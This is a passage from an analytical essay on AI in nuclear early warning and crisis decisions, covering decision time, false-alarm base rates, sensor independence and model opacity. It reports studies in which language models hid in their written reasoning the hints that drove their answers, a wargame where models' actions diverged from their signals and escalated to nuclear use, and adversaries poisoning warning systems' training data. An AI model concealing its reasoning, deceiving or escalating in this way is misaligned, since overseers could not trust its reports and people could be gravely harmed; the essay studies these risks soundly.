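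All these estimates assume that things go smoothly. Blair noted that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, among the biases that affect leaders. The same bias could affect the people who write launch timelines.

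The timeline also describes only one kind of nuclear decision. Congress ordered a study of the problem from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. For that study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 specialists and ran two tabletop exercises. They judged that a president would be most likely to consider a quick nuclear strike after an adversary had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, with hours or days to decide. They considered a massive attack on American nuclear forces the least likely case, though it is also the one in which a false alarm could do the most damage.

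### Judging in a hurry

Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, call time pressure "the biggest distortion of all" to rational nuclear decisions. They use psychology's common distinction between fast thinking, which relies on intuition and first impressions, and slow thinking, which weighs evidence and consequences. Fast thinking works well when people have experience to draw on, but no president has experience of nuclear war.

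Someone with half an hour can ask whether a sensor has failed, whether test data has leaked into the live system, or whether the object is a research rocket. With three minutes, the same person will probably start from the explanation on the screen and have time only to accept or reject it. Slovic and Lin cite the political scientist Michael Mazarr, who studied decisions driven by what he calls imperatives, calls to action that feel so obviously right that nobody compares alternatives. "We must launch before we lose the missiles" could easily become such an imperative.

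Haste also leaves less time for checking. Suppose each check takes two minutes and independently exposes 80 percent of false alarms. Seven minutes allows three checks, which together would miss 0.8 percent of false alarms. Three minutes allows only one, which would miss 20 percent. Cutting the time by a little more than half therefore makes a false alarm 25 times as likely to go undetected.

The June 1980 false alarm shows how little time there could be to check a warning. Officers doubted the data almost at once, but NORAD took about half an hour to report formally that there was no attack, roughly as long as a Russian missile would take to arrive.

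Slovic and Lin argue from general research on judgement and from wartime history, not from an experiment that varied how much time people had. More time would probably help, but it wouldn't guarantee a good decision. The people in the Iran surveys had no deadline, and many still changed their answers when they saw the two nuclear options side by side. Chambers and colleagues point out that groupthink and bad assumptions can also lead to miscalculation, and that relieving time pressure is useful only if it improves the decision.

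The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that a president short of time might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. The first error is worse for a country whose submarines can retaliate later, because waiting too long would lose it some missiles, whereas launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Officials in the Carter administration seem to have had a similar concern. According to a critique that the National Security Archive published, a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

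### Too much to read

Time pressure gets worse when there is more to take in. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. Some of this material will be false. The Genetic Literacy Project (2026) republished part of an article arguing that AI-made videos, invented eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data overload analysts and leave leaders less time to decide.

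Slovic and Lin worry about true information as well as false, though false information is the easier problem to recognise. In their example of a military exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and an anxious official sees this as possible preparation for a strike. The movement could equally be defensive, since dispersing launchers protects them from attack. Better sensors would not settle the question, because it depends on the other side's intentions.

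Receiving too many reports also changes who makes the judgement. If a team can assess 20 reports in the time available and software supplies 60, someone or something has to choose which 40 to leave out, or write a summary that the team will depend on.

### Can AI buy time?

Supporters of AI in warning and decision support can answer that it would relieve this pressure. In Blair's timeline, 10 of the 20 minutes of procedure pass before the president starts to deliberate. People spend much of that time comparing reports, contacting each other and explaining the situation, and software could speed up some of this work. Agahi argues that human analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data during a crisis, and that AI could process it more efficiently.

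Briefings could improve too. Chambers and colleagues noted in 2019 that a president in the most urgent cases would probably hear about the attack by voice or video call, without the visual aids that help presidents follow a hurricane. The Air Force was already leading work on a display for this purpose. A good map could convey in seconds what takes an officer a minute to describe. If software helps officers identify a false alarm by minute 3, they don't have to call the president.

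Detecting the missiles themselves faster would help much less, because their flight time limits how much warning is possible. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would gain only "seconds or minutes", and suggest giving priority to reducing false alarms. A few extra minutes would still matter, though, because the president has only seven to decide.

The largest gains might come before a launch. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice when something changed, but Chambers and colleagues say this skill has declined. Software that learns normal patterns might help restore it and give leaders hours or days of extra warning. Chambers and colleagues recognise that officials could read too much into the warnings, but they think the harm would be limited because early warnings would prompt only planning and discussion.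 This seems too optimistic, because the planning could lead a government to raise its alert level, which might alarm the adversary.

Suppose that software works as its supporters hope and cuts the time for assessment and briefing from 10 minutes to 7. The president's time to think is then:

Thinking time = deadline − assessment and briefing − time spent on extra material

| | Deadline (minute) | Assessment and briefing | Extra material | Thinking time |
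|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 17 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| With the software, nothing else changes | 17 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The adversary's missiles arrive 3 minutes sooner | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| The software adds 12 items that take 15 seconds each | 17 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Planners expect an answer by minute 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

The president keeps the three minutes gained only if the deadline doesn't move and nothing else fills the time. An adversary could shorten the deadline by moving its submarines closer or building faster weapons, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the software. Extra material is the most likely way to lose the minutes, because nobody has to decide to waste them. Each of the 12 items may be useful, and an adviser who leaves one out risks blame if it turns out to matter.

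In the last row, the software leaves the president worse off than before. Planners have good reason to want an early answer, because each minute of delay raises the risk that an attack will destroy missiles or cut off the president. If exercises show that the briefing can end by minute 7, an answer by minute 12 may start to look reasonable. The president could ignore that expectation, but that would be hard with several generals waiting on the line. Chambers and colleagues say that conference procedures should not pressure the president to decide, and report that the scripts had become "more conversational and less interrogative".

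The argument that AI buys time is sound only if people make a policy decision that software cannot make. They have to reserve the saved minutes for the president and resist later attempts to use them for something else.

### What happened when targeting sped up

The 2026 war against Iran offers some evidence of how a military uses time that AI saves. US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before.

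They also describe how an Army unit had used Maven before the war. The unit's 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq War. Kahn and colleagues write that the system cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staff also shrank by a factor of about 100, so the figure may describe a saving in labour more than in time.

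According to Kahn and colleagues, AI played a key part in US attacks on thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Much of the saved time therefore seems to have gone into striking more targets rather than thinking longer about each one. This supports the worry that an organisation will use saved time for its own priorities.

Agahi cites a strike from the same war as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. One strike is not enough to establish whether faster targeting made such errors more common, because slow targeting can also rely on bad intelligence. That would require comparing error rates before and after the system came into use.

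Maven's time savings do not carry over to nuclear warning. Maven saved hours by automating slow manual work, such as searching images and passing files between offices. The missile warning system has used computers for this kind of work for decades. The whole process already takes less than half an hour, and most of that time goes on missile flight, telephone calls and the launch itself.

The decisions are also different. Commanders in Iran chose targets for an attack they had planned, and could usually postpone a doubtful strike until the next day. They made thousands of such decisions and could learn from the results. A president facing a missile warning would make one decision, about an attack that might not be real, with a deadline someone else had set. Success in choosing targets is therefore weak evidence of how well a president would judge a warning.

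Maven is more relevant to nuclear war as a tool for attack. Software that quickly finds and tracks targets might also find mobile missile launchers, which depend on hiding to survive.

### When both sides speed up

An adversary may then have to decide faster. Suppose two rivals each have seven minutes to think in a crisis, and each can buy a new AI system. The system saves its owner three minutes of assessment. It also helps the owner prepare an attack faster, which cuts the other side's warning by five minutes.

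| | Country B does not buy | Country B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A does not buy** | A has 7 minutes, B has 7 | A has 2 minutes, B has 10 |
| **Country A buys** | A has 10 minutes, B has 2 | A has 5 minutes, B has 5 |

A and B each gain three minutes by buying the system, whatever the other does. But if both buy it, each has five minutes instead of seven. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

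The result depends on the system speeding up attacks as well as assessment. If it only helped its owner understand warnings, the other side would lose nothing and both sides could have 10 minutes. But the two uses rely on similar sensors and software, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which one a country's system is for. Faster computers don't shorten a ballistic missile's flight, so the lost minutes have to come from the period before launch, when an attacker finds targets, makes plans and gives orders.

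Countries with small or vulnerable forces have the most reason to worry about this. The World Economic Forum (2018) warned that an AI system able to track everything might convince an adversary that it could lose its own ability to strike back. The adversary might then look for any way to restore the balance. North Korea, for example, could move its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues describe how American leaders might see the launchers preparing to leave and feel they had only a short time to destroy them. Better surveillance would give North Korea a reason to move sooner and the United States a reason to strike sooner.

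The argument is much weaker for a country whose forces can survive a first strike. In Blair's own timeline, American submarines start to launch at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The seven-minute limit applies to the silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues saw no credible threat to submarines on patrol in 2019, and thought Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large part of the American arsenal. Even if Russia halved the time it needed to prepare an attack, the United States could still retaliate.

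Slovic and Lin argued in 2020 that a president who had ruled out launching on warning would have much more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option, arguing that Russia is less likely to attack if it cannot be sure of destroying the silo missiles before they launch and knows that an American president might order a huge response within minutes. But their own assessment of the submarines weakens this case, because Russia would face devastating retaliation even without a quick launch. Keeping the option adds a little deterrence but also keeps the deadline that makes false alarms so dangerous.

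Even if every submarine is safe at sea, some pressure to decide quickly remains, because someone must also survive to order the use of its weapons. An enemy submarine close to the coast could threaten Washington long before any missile reached the silos. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership to be the most worrying threat to decision time, and warn that a president who doubted the command system might order a launch before it failed.

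## Can a leader judge a warning whose reasoning cannot be seen?

A president with seven minutes to think cannot check a warning from scratch and has to rely on what officers and software have already concluded. Relying on them is easier to justify when someone can find out how they reached their conclusions. A system is opaque when its users cannot find this out.

### What makes the software opaque

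Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains why engineers generally cannot trace how an advanced machine-learning system reaches an output, though they can with a rule-based program. Everything the system has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers, which a person cannot turn into rules that make sense. A missile classifier might rely on how a rocket's brightness changes in flight, or on a quirk of the satellite that recorded most of its training examples, and a person reading the numbers could not tell which.

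SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that models have become harder to understand in this way as their performance has improved, because the largest have billions of such numbers. On the home page for its research on the problem, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made progress in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that they could trace a model's computation through its individual neurons, which researchers had largely passed over in favour of more elaborate methods. This could help engineers who have months to study a model before anyone uses it, but it would be much less help to an officer who has three minutes to judge a warning.

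### Why nuclear warning is a hard case

Machine learning depends on examples, but no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. Shanahan points out that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice and that leaders have seriously considered using them in few crises, so a language model asked about nuclear decisions would have to draw on war games, simulations and theory. Software that classifies missile tracks has more real data, because satellites record launches all the time. But these are tests, space launches and attacks in regional wars, so engineers have to simulate a mass attack on the United States to give the software examples of one.

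A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and they probably would not have thought of the sunlight that fooled Oko in 1983. Even a near-perfect score on simulated attacks and false alarms partly measures how well a program has learned the simulator.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that military AI can do extremely well on data like its training set but falter in new conditions. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port, aircraft disperse and radars may be jammed. Software that learned what is normal in peacetime would then be working with unfamiliar data just when its output mattered most.

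An adversary may also be trying to fool the warning system. SIPRI says this could be done by tampering with the training data or by feeding the finished system misleading inputs. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of how well a system resists either method. A program that detects 99 percent of launches in a random sample may detect fewer when an enemy has looked for the kinds of launch it misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that opacity can let tampering spread unnoticed. Engineers can strengthen a system against deliberate deception, but SIPRI reports that this often makes it worse at detecting threats it has not encountered before.

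Military experts outside the United States have similar doubts. SIPRI cites researchers at Russia's defence ministry who see AI's lack of transparency and robustness as a major constraint on its use in the country's missile forces. It also cites Chinese experts who think their military cannot yet build AI that is trustworthy enough. Some analysts expect nuclear states to keep using rule-based software for this reason.

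### What one alarm is worth

Even a very accurate sensor can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is under way at 1 in every 100,000 checks of a warning system, and that the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm at 1 in every 10,000 checks. In 10 million checks, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

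Chance that an alarm is real = real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 99 / (99 + 1,000) = about 9%

The sensor's accuracy has not changed, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one. An event's base rate is how common it is before any new evidence arrives, and people who hear "99 percent accurate" often forget to ask about it.

A second sensor with the same error rates can settle whether a warning is real if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, because it would then repeat only 1 in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If a fault in shared software makes it repeat half of them, its agreement adds very little evidence.

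| What the leader learns | Real attacks in 10 million checks | False alarms in 10 million checks | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors report it | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault report it | 98 | 500 | 16% |

In the earlier example of launch on warning, a leader needed to be about 95 percent sure that an attack was real. Two alarms would pass that threshold if they were independent but fall far short of it if they were linked, and the screen could look the same either way. A leader who cannot find out whether the sensors share a component cannot tell whether the threshold has been met.

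A leader who is fairly confident that two sensors are independent can still have good reason to doubt an attack when both raise an alarm. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sensors are independent and a 10 percent chance that they share a fault. After two alarms, the chance of an attack is only about 66 percent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possible shared fault, because linked sensors produce double false alarms much more often than independent ones.

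The invented base rate is also much too high for peacetime. If the system made one check a minute, that rate would mean an attack every ten weeks. At one attack in 100 million checks, or about one every 190 years, even two independent alarms would leave the chance of an attack at about 50 percent. In a severe crisis, the rate might be 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would then mean a 91 percent chance of an attack. The same alarm can therefore justify very different conclusions, depending on the political situation. Someone has to judge that situation, and a frightened leader could easily set the base rate too high.

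### Two sources or one?

Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking that two separate systems agree, protects against false alarms because infrared satellites and radars fail for different reasons. Software can weaken that protection even when the sensors stay the same. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes how researchers linked to China's military have designed programs that combine measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Combining them reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails, but it can also make it harder to trace a detection back to the sensors behind it. Under pressure, an operator may accept a high-confidence assessment from the combined system instead of checking that two separate systems agree.

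Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-source rule, though they say it is hard to be very confident. Their evidence comes largely from technical papers and doctrine, and engineers who write about combining data have little reason to describe the rules that duty officers follow. Richter and Tom also list signs that would count against their conclusion, such as software that assesses each type of sensor separately, or combined verdicts that are only advisory. Other states could use the same list to design safer systems.

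The American warning networks also share parts. According to Hayes, the 2011 STRATCOM instruction shows that the regional and strategic networks use the same infrared satellites, and that one control station sends data to both. A report that arrives over both networks may therefore look like two confirmations when it comes from one satellite. The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage in regional warning, in which two satellites observe the same missile from different angles to help locate it. Because both satellites detect infrared light, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between a satellite and a radar.

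Machine learning also links programs in less visible ways. Like the algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, programs from two contractors could make the same mistake if both were trained on the same simulated attacks or built on the same language model.

Lin uses the November 1979 alarm to show how combined data can mislead. He argues that an AI system integrating all the warning data would "almost certainly" have treated the test data as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything that sensors would report in a real attack. In his view, only someone who could look beyond that data would have recognised the error. This holds if the AI had received the same contaminated data as the display. But an AI system with the direct sensor feeds that alerted the officers to the error could have noticed it too. Detecting the error depended on where the false data entered the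 chain and whether a person or machine had a source that bypassed it.

### False confidence before the warning arrives

A leader forms a view of the situation well before any alarm. Shanahan worries, in part, that AI in the intelligence networks around nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in what they know, even if no AI is involved in the launch order. The links between these networks and nuclear command are growing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI is central to its "make sense" part, which turns incoming data into something a commander can use. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

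Suppose an image-recognition program wrongly labels some trucks in a satellite photograph as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst includes the sighting in a report. Two other agencies use a language model to summarise recent intelligence, and both summaries include the sighting but not its source. The president is then told in a briefing that three agencies have reported the movement.

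If the president had put the chance of an imminent attack at 1 percent, and each report was ten times as likely to appear before an attack as at any other time, one report would raise the chance to about 9 percent. Three independent reports would raise it to about 91 percent. But the three reports came from only one observation, so the estimate should stay at about 9 percent and return to 1 percent once someone finds the mistake. Intelligence agencies made errors like this long before AI. Automatic summaries make such errors easier to make because they can repeat a claim in new wording that hides its origin.

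Lin describes an extreme version, in which software does everything from processing the sensor data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. Even a sceptical leader would have nothing to compare that recommendation with.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help to produce nuclear options. This would take little effort, and he is right that a crisis may leave no time to ask. But a general label would soon appear on nearly every document and mean little. Officials would need to disclose which claims came from software and which original observations those claims rest on, so that a reader could see when three reports all rest on the same observation.

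### Can the software explain itself?

Asking the system for its reasons is an obvious remedy. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Doing so often improves the answer, and the text reads like an explanation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it should not count as one without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

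- Each step has to matter to the answer.
- The answer has to depend on the steps.
- The steps have to include every important cause.
- The reasoning has to be sound.

They collect many cases in which written reasoning fails these conditions. In one, researchers gave a language model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented the arithmetic to fit. A general who read that derivation would have seen what looked like a calculation, though the answer came from the hint.

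Researchers often measure the problem by planting such a hint in a question, keeping the cases in which it changes the model's answer, and counting how often the model's reasoning mentions it. In an earlier study that Barez and colleagues cite, the rate was about 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate for hints about what the user believed was only 53.9 percent, which is worrying for intelligence work because a model could slant a summary towards what its reader already thinks and give other reasons for doing so.

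Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave things out. Whichever explanation is right, the effect on a president is the same, because a briefing would contain the answer but probably not the pages of reasoning behind it.

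Asking a system to explain its warning afterwards does not solve this, because the explanation may omit reasoning that shaped the warning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting sentences into their reasoning, then asked the models to explain those answers. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning 35.3 percent of the time when it was plausible and 5.1 percent when it was extreme.

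These hint tests may make written reasoning look worse than it is. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this warning from other researchers and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model needs little reasoning to answer a multiple-choice question with a hint, but it might need a lot to compare six conflicting intelligence reports. Researchers are also training models to give more faithful explanations, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that an improvement on one measure may not carry over to others. None of this research covers the software that sorts missile tracks, which typically gives a label and a score with no written reasoning.

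Tools that read a model's internal activity are an alternative to relying on its own account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them by whether their explanations helped to predict what a model would do when its input changed. In one case, a language model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed two names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30, so the names had been misleading it. Another AI system, asked to predict which changes like this would matter, did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, but in those tests researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the model.

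The method behind that experiment may be more useful for nuclear warning than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can change the input and see how the output changes. Warning officers could rerun their software without the satellites' infrared data, then without the radar data. If it still reported an attack without radar but not without infrared, they would know that the warning rested on the satellites alone. This might take seconds and would not require anyone to understand the program. It would not expose an error already present in both sets of data.

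### Confidence figures and raw data

Software could also report a confidence level with each warning. That figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that warnings with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for nuclear attacks, because there has been no real attack for such software to detect. The Federation of American Scientists notes that generative AI can present false content confidently.

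A program's stated confidence can also depend on how common attacks were in its training data. If engineers train it on simulated events, half of them attacks so that it has plenty of both kinds to learn from, it may treat attacks as if they made up half of all real events. With the sensor in the example above, it would then report 99.99 percent confidence in an attack after a single alarm, when the real chance was 9 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true base rate. A president who hears "high confidence" would need to know whether they had done so, and what base rate they had assumed.

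Access to raw data has the best record of these remedies, because it exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It helps warning officers but not presidents, who cannot read infrared measurements and have no time to learn. Raw data also gets harder to check as the number of sensors grows, and handling large volumes of data is the reason for using the software. A practical compromise is to show each sensor type's result beside the combined one, and to keep at least one data line from each type that bypasses the shared software. This also meets one of Lin's tests for a lower-risk use of AI, that people can carry on competently if the AI fails.

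### Would proven reliability be enough?

People's reasoning cannot be seen either. Petrov spoke of a gut feeling, and an officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, compares errors in missile warning with misdiagnoses by experienced doctors. Shanahan worries about too much trust in machines, but thinks dismissing them in favour of instinct could be just as calamitous. If fair tests showed that a program raised one false alarm for every hundred raised by officers and missed no more attacks than they did, it would be hard to justify preferring the officers because they could give reasons.

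This argument is strong wherever such tests are possible, but it has two weaknesses here. Officers with different training and experience make different mistakes, so they can correct each other, whereas every copy of a program makes the same mistakes. Officers can also use knowledge that is not in the data, as they did in March 1980, when they knew a test was under way. The larger difficulty is running the tests.

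Engineers can test some parts of the job. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missile launches in an uneventful shift at the American satellite control base, and notes that hundreds may occur in a day during a war. Engineers could run new software alongside the existing system, without letting it send warnings, and compare its reports with where each missile landed. If it made no false reports of an attack in 30,000 launches, they could be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of false reports was below 1 in 10,000 launches. At 20 launches a day, this would take about four years. Someone would probably have updated the software by then, and the new version would need new tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour and up-to-date evidence among the assumptions that may not hold for AI agents, which carry out tasks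 with little supervision.

This trial would measure false alarms in ordinary conditions, but not how often the software would miss a mass attack or how it would behave in a crisis or against deliberate deception. To test those, testers would have to use simulations and teams that play the enemy, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. They could also replay the known false alarms, though there are only a few and any competent designer will have prepared for them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) concedes that testers of defence AI may be unable to cover all foreseeable conditions and uncommon scenarios. Software that judges whether an adversary intends to attack is even harder to test, because there is often no clear right answer to compare its judgement with. Lin considers such tasks inherently risky for AI.

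Independence between sensors is the hardest property to establish from experience. Suppose that one sensor has given 30 false alarms and the second has repeated none of them. The second sensor's true repeat rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and a double alarm in the example would then mean only a 50 percent chance of attack. To be confident that a double alarm meant a 99 percent chance of attack, engineers would need about 3,000 false alarms with no repeats. NORAD officials once estimated that their equipment sent out false data two or three times a year. At that rate, 3,000 false alarms would take at least a thousand years to collect.

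Engineers can go faster by deliberately introducing faults into a copy of the system, but they can test only the faults they have thought of. They can also list the sensors, computers, software and training data that each source depends on, and check which are shared. They can finish this long before a crisis, without understanding how the software reasons. A president could then learn in one sentence whether two warnings were independent.

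## Do AI systems push decisions towards escalation?

Warning software helps a president work out what may be happening. Other software could help decide how to respond by drafting options, scoring them and picking which ones go on a briefing slide. According to TechSpot, nuclear policy researcher Tong Zhao said that major powers already use AI in war games, but that it is uncertain how far they have brought it into real military decisions.

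Software that gives advice may lean towards force or restraint. Researchers use the term algorithmic bias for a systematic lean in a system's outputs that comes from its data, design or training. This bias can arise without anyone intending it.

### From data to briefing slide

Imagine that a defence ministry trains a program to rank responses to a crisis. The program has no war between nuclear powers to learn from, so its engineers use the records of 400 war games. Officers mostly run these games to practise fighting, so few of the records describe a crisis in which both sides waited and the danger passed. Records of real wars would also be a poor guide. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst Singer points out that a program trained on data from Iraq and Afghanistan learns little about other conflicts. Singer adds that the civilian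 language models now entering military systems learned largely from the open internet.

The engineers also need each game labelled by its outcome. Their graders mark a game as a success if their own side kept its territory, so a ceasefire after a small withdrawal counts as a failure. Training then adjusts the program to favour whatever led to success. Because the score includes no penalty for risking nuclear war, the program can learn to ignore that risk without anyone instructing it to.

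In a crisis, the adversary moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. An analyst asks the program how to respond to "preparations for a strike". The adversary may only be hiding the launchers, but the question presupposes that it is preparing to attack. A language model drafts four responses, and the program scores each by the chance of keeping territory. The last column shows how the scores would change if the engineers had subtracted 1,000 points times the probability of nuclear war.

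| Response | Chance of keeping territory | Chance of nuclear war | Score for territory alone | Score if nuclear war costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten to use nuclear weapons | 80% | 15% | 80 | −70 |
| Attack the launchers with conventional missiles | 75% | 10% | 75 | −25 |
| Disperse one's own forces | 65% | 3% | 65 | 35 |
| Wait and open talks | 60% | 1% | 60 | 50 |

The slide has room for three responses, so the program leaves out the option of waiting, which would have ranked first under the other score. Every figure on the slide may be accurate. The president sees three options that look reasonable and, like the people in the experiments described earlier, may not ask for a fourth.

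Adding a penalty for nuclear war does not remove the problem, because someone has to choose its size. With a penalty of 100 points instead of 1,000, the nuclear threat and the conventional attack would tie for first place with 65 points, and waiting would still be last with 59. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes James Johnson's warning that training on human data risks "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems.

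### Twenty-one simulated crises

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, objected that few people had tested the claim that AI would destabilise deterrence. Experiments with language models have since provided some evidence. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 by having a single model play every country in a simulated conflict, as Discover Magazine describes. They found that most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

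*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were non-nuclear pressure or force, and ten were nuclear. Payne had scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres, but the models did not see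 the scores.

The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher, and only that model was told about the accident.

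| Share of its 14 appearances in which each model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear use rarely made the other side back down. Payne gives the rate as 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent in another.

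The models differed in how closely their actions matched their signals. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels they usually went further than it had signalled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often did less than it had threatened. Payne treats these gaps as deception, but his description of the rules is unclear about when opponents saw the signals. In one passage, opponents had to decide whether to trust a signal before they saw the action, but in another, the signal became visible only on the next turn. If opponents saw it only then, a false signal could damage the sender's reputation but could not mislead anyone on the turn it was sent.

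GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than the other models' did when a game had a deadline. The median score of its highest action per game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, it wrote on the last turn that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

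This time pressure differed from a president's because the model had as much opportunity to reason on the last turn as on the first, but it would get no more turns. The deadline games also used more frightening stories, including one about the overthrow of the government, which may explain part of the change. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the stories. In earlier rounds, reported in an appendix, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike story when there was no deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

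### What the 95 percent counts

Many headlines reported that AI had chosen nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. In Payne's paper, 95 percent is the share of games in which at least one of the two sides took an action with a score of 450 or more. This happened in 20 of the 21 games, each of which contained many decisions.

The average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9 percent chance of being nuclear use, then:

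Chance of at least one nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.91³² = about 95%

A model could therefore avoid nuclear use in more than nine out of ten decisions and still produce the headline. The real choices were not independent, but the actual rate was in this range. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above this level at most 11 percent of the time.

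The label "tactical use" is also too broad. The actions that score 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a game could count as nuclear use when a model had only made a threat. Payne reports three cases in which models made strategic threats before any nuclear use. Even if no weapon went off in any of those games, 17 of the 21 games would still count as nuclear use.
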